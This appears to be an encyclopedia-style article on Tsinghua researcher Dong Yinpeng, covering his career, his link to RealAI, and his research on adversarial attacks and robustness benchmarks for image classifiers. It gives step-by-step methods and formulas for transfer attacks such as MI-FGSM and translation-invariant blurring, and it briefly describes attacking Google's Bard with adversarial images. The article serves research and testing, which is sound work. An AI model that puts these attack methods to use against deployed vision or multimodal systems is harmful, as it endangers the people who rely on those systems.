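# Dong Yinpeng: research on adversarial attacks, robustness testing and AI safety

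## Dong Yinpeng's career, Zhu Jun's group and RealAI

Dong Yinpeng (董胤蓬) is a Chinese computer scientist and an assistant professor at the College of AI of Tsinghua University in Beijing. He looks for inputs that make machine-learning models fail, and works on ways to measure and reduce that weakness. His first papers dealt mainly with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Since 2023 he has worked increasingly on language models, image generators and multimodal models (language models that also take images as input).

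Adversarial robustness matters because a model can score well on ordinary test pictures and still fail on one that somebody has deliberately altered. Face-recognition systems, medical software and self-driving cars all use such models, and their errors can cost money or injure someone. Robustness tests can detect this weakness, which ordinary accuracy tests miss, but only for the kind of attacker the testers had in mind.

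### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Dong's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), shows a photograph of the Alps that a classifier labels "Alps" with 94.39% confidence. When a noise pattern, multiplied by 0.06 to make it faint, is added, a person still sees the same mountains, but the classifier labels the image "dog" with 99.99% confidence. In a second example, the label changes from puffer fish (97.99%) to crab (100.00%). The classifier is more confident in the wrong label both times, so discarding low-confidence outputs would not have caught either error.

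The formal definition is short. Write C(x) for the category that the classifier assigns to the image x, and y for the correct category. An altered image x* is an adversarial example if

C(x*) ≠ y and D(x*, x) ≤ ε

where D measures the distance between two images and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Without a budget the task would be trivial, since the attacker could paste a dog over the mountains. The usual choice for D is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255, which recurs in Dong's papers, lets every value move by up to 16 steps, or about 6% of the range. The choice is partly one of convenience. Dong concedes that many real threats fall outside such limits, and keeps to them because they are intuitive and most other researchers use them.

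To find x*, an attacker runs something like training in reverse. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss, within the budget:

x* = arg max J(x′, y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here J is the loss. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this problem usually can't be solved exactly, so every practical attack is an approximation. A failed attack therefore proves little about the model, because a better approximation may still succeed.

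An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong category. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give one particular category chosen in advance. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Researchers choose the counting rule for each study, so two success rates are hard to compare without knowing the rule behind each. Dong and colleagues count the whole test set for targeted attacks, but for untargeted attacks they count only the images that the classifier had right beforehand.

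The attacker's level of access to the model makes the largest difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target's parameters and gradients. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. Using it, an attacker can reach success rates close to 100% against ordinarily trained models, even on a small budget. Owners of commercial systems rarely give such access. Dong's example is face unlock on a phone, where an attacker cannot see inside the recognition model and so cannot compute its gradients.

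Black-box attacks do not use the target's parameters or gradients. Some send the target many queries and learn from its answers, which may be probabilities for each category or only the predicted category. Queries can cost money, and sending many of them may expose the attacker. A transfer attack avoids these queries. The attacker builds an adversarial image using surrogate models, whose inner workings are accessible, and then tries it on the target. This can work because an image made to mislead one model has some chance of misleading another. When Dong began his doctorate, that chance was often low, and raising it became his first large project.

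A "black-box" attacker can still know something about the target model. In the 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues assume that a transfer attacker has the training data and can train a surrogate on it. But when Dong, Chen and colleagues attacked Google's chatbot in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), they knew neither the design nor the training data of its underlying model.

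### From Tsinghua student to assistant professor

Dong, a native of Handan in Hebei province, entered Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology in 2013 and received his bachelor's degree in 2017, ranking second of 107 according to his CV. His early papers, not yet mainly about security, include work on the movement of crowds, on making neural networks easier to interpret, and on shrinking them to use less memory and run faster. He did the work on shrinking networks with Li Jianguo of Intel Labs China, where Dong was an intern in 2017.

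Adversarial examples became Dong's main research subject when he began his doctorate in autumn 2017 under Zhu Jun, a professor in the same department. That autumn, Dong and two fellow students, Liao Fangzhou and Pang Tianyu, won all three tracks of an attack-and-defence competition at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The first method in his thesis, an attack that uses momentum, came out of that competition.

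In the thesis, dated December 2021, Dong identifies three problems in the field and proposes a solution to each. Black-box attacks succeeded too rarely or needed too many queries, so he presents two transfer attacks and a query attack on face recognition. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, used examples that were too similar, so he presents a training method that draws on more varied ones. Researchers also had no adequate way to compare the robustness of different models, so he presents a benchmark for image classifiers. In December 2022 the China Computer Federation gave the thesis its outstanding dissertation award, which went to ten people in the country, according to his CV.

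Dong stayed in the department from January 2022 as a postdoctoral researcher funded by a national programme for young researchers, and continued to work with Zhu. According to Tsinghua University, he has been an assistant professor at the College of AI since February 2025 and is also assistant to the dean there. On a homepage last updated in August 2024, Dong described his field as machine learning, deep learning and their uses in computer vision, and said he had recently been working on the trustworthiness of generative models. His current homepage describes it as "machine learning and AI safety".

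Dong did most of this work with a recurring group of collaborators. Su Hang, a researcher in Zhu's laboratory, co-wrote most of the main papers, and Dong thanks him for guidance on all of the doctoral work. Pang Tianyu worked with Dong on the 2017 competition and much of the early research on attacks and defences. Yang Xiao worked with Dong on the benchmark and several studies of face recognition. Chen Huanran has been a collaborator since 2023. He is second author of the Bard paper and first author of a study of how to combine surrogate models and of two papers on turning image generators into robust classifiers.

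Dong's role has also changed. His current homepage lists twelve papers for 2025 and marks him as corresponding author, usually a senior role, on six. He shares first authorship on one. The recent results are therefore largely the work of teams he leads or joins, and it would be wrong to credit them to him alone.

### RealAI

RealAI (瑞莱智慧) is a Chinese AI security company. It began in July 2018 with the backing of Tsinghua's Institute for AI, according to *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a report from the Chinese venture-capital news site 投中网. It offers software platforms and industry-specific products, both centered on security.

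The report also describes RealAI's field as safe, reliable and controllable "third-generation AI", a term that can be traced to Zhu's group. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua professor who sat on Dong's thesis committee, published "Toward third-generation artificial intelligence" with Zhu and Su in 2020. Dong cites the article when he explains that adversarial examples exist because a deep network models statistical regularities among the features of its data without capturing their essential features or causal relations.

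In July 2026 RealAI announced two funding rounds, B1 and B2, totalling several hundred million yuan. The investors include a digital-trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group, a seed fund of Tsinghua alumni and Xinglian Capital (星连资本). The company plans to spend the money on secure large-model systems and on bringing them into critical business operations. A notice in *National Business Daily*, *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (可, 2026), has almost the same wording as the other report of the funding, so both are probably based on one company announcement. Neither gives a valuation or the amount raised in each round.

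The evidence of Dong's tie to the company lies in the affiliation lines of three papers:

| Paper | Authors listed with RealAI | Dong's affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 benchmark | Xiao Zihao only | Tsinghua |
| 2023 Bard study | All nine, in one shared block | Tsinghua and RealAI, without individual marks |
| 2024 study of scaling laws | All five, by individual marks | Tsinghua and RealAI |

The last of these, *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is the most explicit because it uses numbers to link each author to their institutions. All five authors, including Dong and Zhu, are listed under RealAI, so the listing is weak evidence of anyone's position there. It could reflect a job, a part-time advisory role or a joint project, and the paper does not name a post for either man. The 2019 paper lists both Dong and Zhu under Tsinghua alone.

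Dong has published under RealAI's name, but Tsinghua University's biography of him, his CV and his homepages list no post there, either as a founder or as an employee. This is some evidence that he held none, because his 2024 homepage does list internships at Intel, Tencent and Nvidia. The affiliation is still worth knowing when reading the papers that carry it, because a company that sells protection against attacks has a commercial interest in results that show how well attacks work.

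### Attacks as a form of testing

Dong argues for publishing attacks because they serve as tests. Deep networks are too complex, and their inputs have too many dimensions, for anyone to work out their weak points from theory, so attacks are a convenient substitute. He warns that a model deployed without enough security testing may become a serious threat, and cites a study in which an attack exposed a fragile lane-detection model in a commercial self-driving system. He says attacks also help researchers compare models in ways that ordinary accuracy cannot, offer clues to how deep learning works, and supply the examples for adversarial training.

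At the end of his thesis, Dong writes that mainstream defences such as adversarial training raise robustness without solving the underlying problem, since models trained on data alone still fit statistical patterns. His long-term aim then was a new kind of AI that combines learning with prior knowledge and logical rules. He does not mention logical rules on his current homepage, where he describes "advancing the scientific understanding of frontier models and algorithms" as a foundation for safe and trustworthy systems. The models he names include language models, multimodal models and diffusion models, which are commonly used to generate images.

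Testing before release is easiest for the developer, who has access to the model and its gradients. Tsinghua University reports in its biography of Dong that OpenAI has used his attack work to evaluate the robustness of its o1 model, but it cites no document and gives no date. Outsiders usually have to wait until a product is public. Dong and colleagues tested Bard in September 2023, two months after the update they were examining reached users, and they had to build their adversarial images on other models.

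## How the transfer attacks work

When Dong began his doctorate in 2017, a transfer attacker had two standard methods, and both had a drawback. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here ∇J is the gradient of the surrogate model's loss, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore moves by the whole budget in the direction that should raise the loss. This works if the loss keeps rising linearly to the edge of the budget. Often it doesn't, so FGSM fails on many images even against the surrogate.

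The iterative version, I-FGSM, divides the budget into T steps of size α = ε/T and computes a new gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, but its images usually transfer worse than those of FGSM. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes this trade-off in terms borrowed from model training, with FGSM underfitting the surrogate and I-FGSM overfitting it, which produces an image suited to the quirks of one model.

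### The momentum update

Their solution, MI-FGSM, chooses each step from a running total of past gradients. It borrows momentum, a technique that speeds up and steadies the training of models. The attack runs as follows:

1. Set α = ε/T, start from the original image x₀ = x, and set the running total g₀ to zero.
2. Compute the gradient ∇J(xₜ, y) on the surrogate.
3. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, ‖∇J‖₁, and add it to the total: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁.
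4. Move each pixel by the sign of the total: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete.

The division in step 3 keeps a single large gradient from outweighing the rest, since gradients vary a good deal in size from one step to the next. The decay factor μ sets how much the older gradients count. At μ = 0 the method is plain I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. The attack's success rate against other models was highest when μ was around 1.

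In a two-pixel image with ε = 16, T = 10 and μ = 1, each step changes a pixel by 1.6. If the first gradient is (3, 1) and the second is (−1, 3), I-FGSM moves the first pixel up by 1.6 and then back to its starting value, while the second pixel ends 3.2 higher. With momentum, the normalised gradients (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75) add up to (0.5, 1). Both entries are positive, so the second step raises both pixels again and both end 3.2 higher.

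For the tests, presented at the CVPR conference in 2018, Dong and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. All the models under test classified these photographs correctly before the attack. The budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, and the two iterative attacks took ten steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the untargeted success rates in per cent included these:

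| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Momentum had the highest success rate in all twelve tested pairings of one ordinarily trained model with another. The overfitting pattern was less regular, because I-FGSM beat FGSM in two pairings, both with Inception v3 as the target.

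Dong and colleagues found, over 1,000 images, that successive updates point in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They also found that I-FGSM transfers less well as the number of steps rises from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's transfer success stays level. Their explanation is that steadier updates carry the image out of poor local maxima, small regions where the surrogate errs but other models do not. This is conjecture, since they inferred it from the steadier directions and did not observe it directly.

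They also mention a simpler possibility, that steps that agree do not cancel out, so the total change to the image is larger, and larger changes may transfer better. In the two-pixel example, I-FGSM changes one pixel and MI-FGSM changes two, under the same budget. Later measurements fit this explanation. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises as a set of altered images departs further from the originals. At a budget of 8/255, I-FGSM scored 11.7 and MI-FGSM 30.3. Dong and colleagues also ran tests that capped the combined size of all the pixel changes, and attacks with momentum still did better. But those tests don't rule out the simpler explanation, because an attack whose steps cancel out uses less of that budget too.

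### Attacking several surrogates at once

An image that fools several models is more likely to exploit something that the target shares with them. To attack K surrogates together, Dong and colleagues average their logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each category before turning them into probabilities:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + … + w_K l_K(x), with weights that add up to 1

Dong and his colleagues average the surrogate models' logits, compute a single loss from the result and run MI-FGSM on that loss. With Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 as surrogates, this fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. Averaging the probabilities gave 83.3% and averaging the losses 81.9%, so what they average matters less than using three surrogates instead of one.

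The attack was much weaker against models that had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made on other models as well as on itself. Dong and colleagues attacked three such models in turn, each time with six surrogates that included the other two, and had success rates of 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3%. These rates were about twice those of I-FGSM, enough to show that the defences were not secure, but most of the images still failed to fool the target model.

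### The NIPS 2017 competition

An attack can look stronger than it is when the attacker chooses the models it is tested on. Google Brain's 2017 competition at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, was a harder test because other teams had built the defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), which Dong and other winners co-authored, describes the rules and results. Each team submitted a program, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. They set the perturbation budget at 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100 images and allowed 500 seconds per batch. The attackers could not query the defences.

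The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The Tsinghua team, TSAIL, won the untargeted track with the momentum method MI-FGSM on eight averaged surrogates, three of which had undergone ensemble adversarial training. Its attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, against 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline, and beat the next team by only half a percentage point. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each attack's success rate against the defence that resisted it best, which was 13.6% for TSAIL and 34.1% for the runner-up. A user who cares most about the hardest defence might therefore have preferred the runner-up.

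In the targeted track TSAIL scored 40.2%, with the runner-up at 36.9%. This was hardly a success for transfer. The team had seen no transfer at all in its targeted attacks, so it attacked widely used public models directly. The score therefore probably depends on how many defences were built on those models. Every targeted attack had at least one defence that it never beat. (TSAIL's winning defence was a network that removes adversarial noise.)

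Others soon improved on the winning attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient. This raised the average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0% against a set of leading defences and baselines from the competition. The 2017 entries had to be open source, and Sharma and Le (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, report that entrants in the 2018 contest could build directly on them.

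### Shifting the image

Dong's next attack targeted defended models. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) mapped which parts of a picture various classifiers relied on. Ordinarily trained models relied on similar regions, while defended models relied on different ones. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the defences, which either train the model on different data or transform the picture before classifying it. An adversarial image made on an ordinarily trained surrogate is closely tied to the regions that the surrogate uses, so it may leave the regions a defended model uses almost unchanged.

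Their remedy is to find one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Write Tᵢⱼ(x) for the image shifted by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. The attacker then maximises

Σ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x*), y)

where the weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing 225 gradients at every step would be slow. But each copy contributes its own gradient, shifted back into line with the original image. If the gradient is nearly the same for every copy, all 225 terms are shifted versions of one gradient. Adding them with their weights is the same as convolving that gradient with a 15 × 15 kernel W, which amounts to blurring it. The one-step version becomes

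x* = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x, y))

where ∗ is convolution. The same blur fits into MI-FGSM or any other gradient attack, at almost no extra cost.

The authors justify the assumption behind this shortcut by translation invariance, the tendency of image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears. They checked it by shifting 1,000 images by up to ten pixels, and found that the loss of four models changed smoothly. This check is weaker than it seems, because the derivation depends on gradients and they measured only losses. If shifts left the loss exactly unchanged, the gradient would move with the image, and shifting it back would return the original gradient without any blur. The blur may work for another reason, such as removing fine detail specific to the surrogate.

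The blur makes attacks more effective against defended models. Using four ordinary surrogate models, Dong and colleagues combined it with Xie's resizing and padding and fooled eight defences, including TSAIL's own winning defence, 82% of the time on average. The same attack averaged 62% without the blur, so the blur accounts for only part of the 82%. Adding the blur to MI-FGSM raised its average from 46% to 73%.

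On ordinary models the benefit is less clear. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, with ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. Adding the blur to MI-FGSM raised its success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% against Swin, an undefended transformer. This fits the account of differing regions, since the blur is designed to spread an attack beyond the surrogate's regions, which helps less when the target uses the same ones. For ordinary models, Dong and colleagues chose a smaller 7 × 7 kernel, which improved on the plain attacks in most cases.

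### The common weakness attack

Attackers rarely use many surrogate models, because each one adds computation to every step. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sought to make attacks that use only a few surrogates more effective. The paper was presented at ICLR in 2024 and lists Dong as a corresponding author, affiliated with both Tsinghua and RealAI.

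For each model i, let pᵢ be the locally best adversarial image nearest to x, and let Hᵢ describe how sharply the loss curves at that point. Write L for the loss with its sign reversed, so that a low L means a successful attack. Near pᵢ it is approximately

L(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

Chen and colleagues argue from earlier theory that the first term leaves little room for improvement, since local optima in neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. That leaves the second term, and they derive an upper limit for its average over models:

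average of (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ) ≤ (average of ‖Hᵢ‖) × (average of ‖x − pᵢ‖²)

A good adversarial image should therefore lie where the loss is flat, so that a slightly different model still gets it wrong, and close to the best point for every surrogate. Dong and coauthors call such an image a common weakness. They derive their limit by assuming that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models.

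Each round of the attack begins with a small step that makes the adversarial image less effective. Continuing from there favours flat regions, where such a step reduces the image's effectiveness only slightly. The attack then takes a small step against each surrogate in turn, which favours directions on which their gradients agree. Finally, it adds the net movement to a momentum total, which determines the actual step.

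Using six surrogates and 31 test models, Chen and colleagues achieved a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM with averaged logits on leading defended models. Their attack needs twice as much computation per step, but it still did better when run for half as many steps. On some targets, most of the gain came from including a related model among the surrogates. Against XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained model, MI-FGSM succeeded on 19.8% of images. The search for flat regions alone raised that to 26.9%, and the full attack, whose surrogates included a smaller adversarially trained XCiT, reached 71.7%. The attack would probably succeed less often if the attacker could not guess the target's model family.

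### Does transfer resemble generalisation?

Dong and colleagues' 2017 paper compares making an adversarial image to training a model, an analogy that runs through all this work. The surrogates correspond to the training data, and fooling an unseen model corresponds to performing well on unseen data. If the analogy holds, whatever helps models generalise should help adversarial images transfer. Momentum, more surrogates, shifted copies and flat regions all have counterparts in training, and all of them improved transfer.

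These successes partly reflect selection, since researchers tend to publish the borrowed ideas that work. Wang and colleagues tested an attack based on Adam, a leading training algorithm, and it averaged 36.3%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, expressed the analogy mathematically. They define an image's transferability error as the gap between its expected loss over all possible models and the highest expected loss that any image within the budget can reach. They prove that this error is at most twice the largest gap, over all possible inputs, between the average loss on the surrogates and the expected loss over all models. Learning theory limits a model's error on new data in the same way. The limit is tighter when the surrogates are more numerous and more varied, and experiments with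 54 models supported this.

But the analogy is imperfect. Learning theory usually treats training examples as independent draws, but surrogates trained on the same pictures are not independent, so Yao and colleagues needed newer tools from information theory to relax that assumption. Their expected loss covers only models drawn from the same distribution as the surrogates, and a defended target may lie well outside it. They also cite an analysis by Fan and colleagues suggesting that flatness alone cannot account for transfer. The analogy has been a good source of ideas for attacks, but it does not explain why two particular models make the same mistake.

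### The momentum attack as a baseline

By 2026 MI-FGSM had become a standard component of other attacks. Wang and colleagues use it as the default base for four of their six classes of attack, including those that transform the image and those that use several surrogates. As an attack in its own right it is now weak. Their published averages include the ResNet-50 surrogate itself, which most methods fool nearly every time. Leaving it out gives these averages over the other twelve models, five of them defended:

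| Attack, with ResNet-50 as surrogate | Average success on the other twelve models (%) |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 33.1 |
| MEF, the best of the gradient-based attacks | 75.7 |
| OPS, the best of the image-transforming attacks | 90.4 |

The first three rank in the same order that Dong and colleagues found in 2017, now on newer models that include transformers. MEF searches for flat regions, so its result further supports the idea behind the common weakness attack. Attacks have improved more slowly against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, where MI-FGSM scores 40.6% and MEF scores 47.6%. Both scores may include ordinary errors, because the scoring formula counts every wrong answer, even those the model would give without an attack.

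Other researchers score transfer differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual measure as the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. This measure favours FGSM because it excludes the many images on which FGSM fails to fool the surrogate.

Tao and colleagues criticise MI-FGSM for using only the sign of the accumulated gradient, which means it isn't guaranteed to converge to a maximum of the loss, even on simple problems. They replaced the sign with a scaling that guarantees convergence if the loss is concave. This raised the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-34 to Inception v3 only from 36.8% to 38.4%, so poor convergence is probably not what limits transfer. A recent attack, NCS, reached 62.8% on the same pair, but it took about fourteen times as long as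 MI-FGSM and changed the images more visibly.

A new attack can beat MI-FGSM and still be weaker than other existing attacks. Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, a 2021 variant of MI-FGSM, and blamed unfair comparisons in the original papers.

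## Measuring and improving the robustness of image classifiers

Defences are as easy to compare badly as attacks. Papers on a new defence often give one number, the model's accuracy under attack at one perturbation budget, and a different budget can reverse the order of two models. In this invented example, two defended classifiers face the same attack at four budgets:

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy of defence A (%) | Accuracy of defence B (%) |
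|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 90 | 80 |
| 4/255 | 70 | 65 |
| 8/255 | 45 | 50 |
| 16/255 | 10 | 30 |

A researcher who tests at 4/255 will recommend A, and one who tests at 8/255 will recommend B. Both have measured correctly.

One group found that transformers, a newer network design, were more robust than the older convolutional networks, while another found no advantage. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attributed the conflicting results to the different budgets the two groups had used.

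### Robustness curves and the 2020 benchmark

Dong's remedy is to report the whole curve. The benchmark that Dong and colleagues presented at CVPR in 2020 uses two robustness curves:

- **Accuracy against perturbation budget.** For each image, a binary search finds the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. The accuracy at any budget is then the share of images that need a larger one.
- **Accuracy against attack strength.** The budget stays fixed while the number of iterations or queries grows. Two defences may both end at zero, but one that lasts 100 iterations costs the attacker more than one that fails after ten.

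The benchmark covers 16 models. Eight classify CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and eight classify ImageNet photographs. Each group has one ordinary model and seven with a defence. Dong and colleagues count 15 attacks: five white-box, four transfer, four score-based and two decision-based. They count three gradient methods twice, as both white-box and transfer attacks, so there are 12 distinct methods.

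Query attacks are either score-based or decision-based. Score-based methods such as NES make small random changes to the image and estimate the gradient from how the target model's probabilities change. Decision-based methods have only the predicted category, so they can't estimate the gradient this way. The Boundary attack takes a random walk along the border between correctly and incorrectly classified images, looking for a misclassified image closer to the original. Dong worked on both kinds. His evolutionary attack, first developed against face recognition, needs fewer queries than the random walk, and his P-RGF method uses a surrogate model to improve the gradient estimate.

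These are some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks:

| Model | No attack | FGSM (white-box) | I-FGSM (white-box) | NES (score-based) | NATTACK (score-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
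| ADP (several varied models) | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| RSE (random noise in the model) | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 79.7 | 48.6 |

Adversarial training produced the most robust models, but they were somewhat less accurate on unmodified images. It also improved robustness to attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm, the combined size of all the pixel changes, even though the models had trained against the ℓ∞ limit. Testing with a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. ADP, for example, matched PGD-AT under the one-step FGSM attack but was far less robust to attacks that took several steps.

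RSE's random noise makes adversarial examples harder to find by querying, but does not remove them. The noise changes the model's outputs from one query to the next, which spoils the gradient estimate NES relies on, so RSE looks like the best defence in the table when tested only with NES. But NATTACK, which searches for a whole region of adversarial images instead of estimating a gradient, cuts RSE's accuracy to 48.6%, and a white-box attack cuts it to 23.5%.

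In the benchmark's main example of a change in rank, TRADES beats PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 but loses to it at ε = 0.15. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the second budget is about 38 on the 0–255 scale, nearly five times what either model was trained against. In the same benchmark, Dong's own momentum attack transferred better than I-FGSM on ImageNet but no better on CIFAR-10.

### ARES-Bench

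Dong's group publishes its attack and testing code as ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety). ARES-Bench, the larger study built on it, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025. Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models with three white-box and five transfer attacks. They also measured accuracy on ten sets of pictures without a pixel attack, including sketches, blurred photographs and objects seen from odd angles.

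The most robust model was a large Swin transformer with adversarial training, which kept 62.3% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The best convolutional network, ConvNextL, kept 60.1%, and the strongest earlier model in the comparison, XciTL, kept 49.6%. Much of the lead over XciTL may come from the training recipe. A small Swin model kept 48.7% with plain adversarial training, and 55.6% after Liu and colleagues added techniques such as blending pairs of training images.

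In ARES-Bench, the ranking of two models also changes between attack budgets that researchers commonly use. Both are adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152, one trained against changes of up to 16/255 and the other against changes of up to 4/255. At 4/255, the first scored 41.0% and the second 46.7%, but at 8/255 the first scored higher. Someone who saw only the 4/255 results would choose the model that is less robust at 8/255.

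### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Most researchers who want to rank models instead test them all at one fixed perturbation budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of the same name that uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are iterative gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one works by querying the model. They run in turn, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

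Accuracy measured under a particular attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, so a curve drawn with a weak attack is too high at every point. Croce and colleagues therefore care most about the strength of the attack, and they criticise the 2020 benchmark for leaving out some of the best attacks and defences of the time. In a few cases, its accuracies were higher than those in the papers that introduced the defences.

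RobustBench is reliable partly because it excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each image before answering. Such features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Dong's benchmark accepts these classifiers, so it could show how randomness affects query attacks. RobustBench's fixed budget would also hide the reversal between the two ResNet-152 models. ARES-Bench combines the two approaches by drawing its white-box curves with AutoAttack, but those tests needed so much computation that they were limited to 1,000 images.

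A standard attack can also be a poor test of a kind of defence that nobody had thought of when the attack was designed. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that use dummy classes. Zhu Jun and Su Hang are co-authors, but Dong is not. In these defences, a model for ten categories has twenty outputs, so each category, such as "cat", has a dummy partner. Training steers altered cat pictures towards the dummy, which the model then reads as "cat". AutoAttack works by raising some other output above "cat", but the easiest one to raise is the dummy, which still gives the right answer.

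Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both outputs, with more weight on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one such defence had an accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack's 4,900 steps, 32.01% after 100 steps of the new attack and 29.52% after 1,000. Dummy classes need no randomness, zero gradients or optimisation loop, so RobustBench's three exclusions would not obviously cover them. The leaderboard's other safeguard would help more, because it invites attacks tailored to particular models and lists, next to the AutoAttack score, the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached.

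### The denoiser

Dong's own defences have also faced tailored attacks. The first was the high-level representation guided denoiser, a network that removes noise from each image before an ordinary classifier processes it. His team won the defence track of the 2017 competition with it, and Liao Fangzhou, Dong and others presented it at CVPR in 2018.

A denoiser trained only to restore the original pixels leaves a little noise, which the classifier's successive layers amplify. Liao's team instead trained theirs to minimise the difference between the outputs of the classifier's late layers for the clean image and for the denoised one.

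This worked in the competition, where attackers had no access to the defences. But in April 2018, before the CVPR presentation, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini gave the attacker full access to the denoiser and the classifier, and reduced accuracy to 0%. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) group the denoiser with other defences that clean the input, and write that tailored attacks can evade most of them.

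### The diffusion classifier

Their alternative, presented at ICML in 2024, does without an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture, and it can take a label as a hint. The right label should help it most. The classifier therefore adds noise to the image, has the model predict that noise under each label in turn, and picks the label with the smallest error:

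p(y|x) = exp(−E_y) / Σₖ exp(−E_k)

Here E_y is the weighted average of the squared error under label y over many noise levels. The formula is Bayes' theorem with all labels assumed equally likely beforehand. It replaces the log-probability of the image given the label with −E_y, which is strictly only a lower bound on that log-probability.

Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfect diffusion model would keep 100% accuracy under attack. This is weak support for their method, because they fitted the perfect model to the test images as well as the training images. The real model kept 35.94% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They suspected that it handled attacked images poorly because these were unlike its training images, so they added a preliminary step to repair them. Without using a label, this step changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make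 the image more probable under the diffusion model. The updates use momentum, as Dong's transfer attack does.

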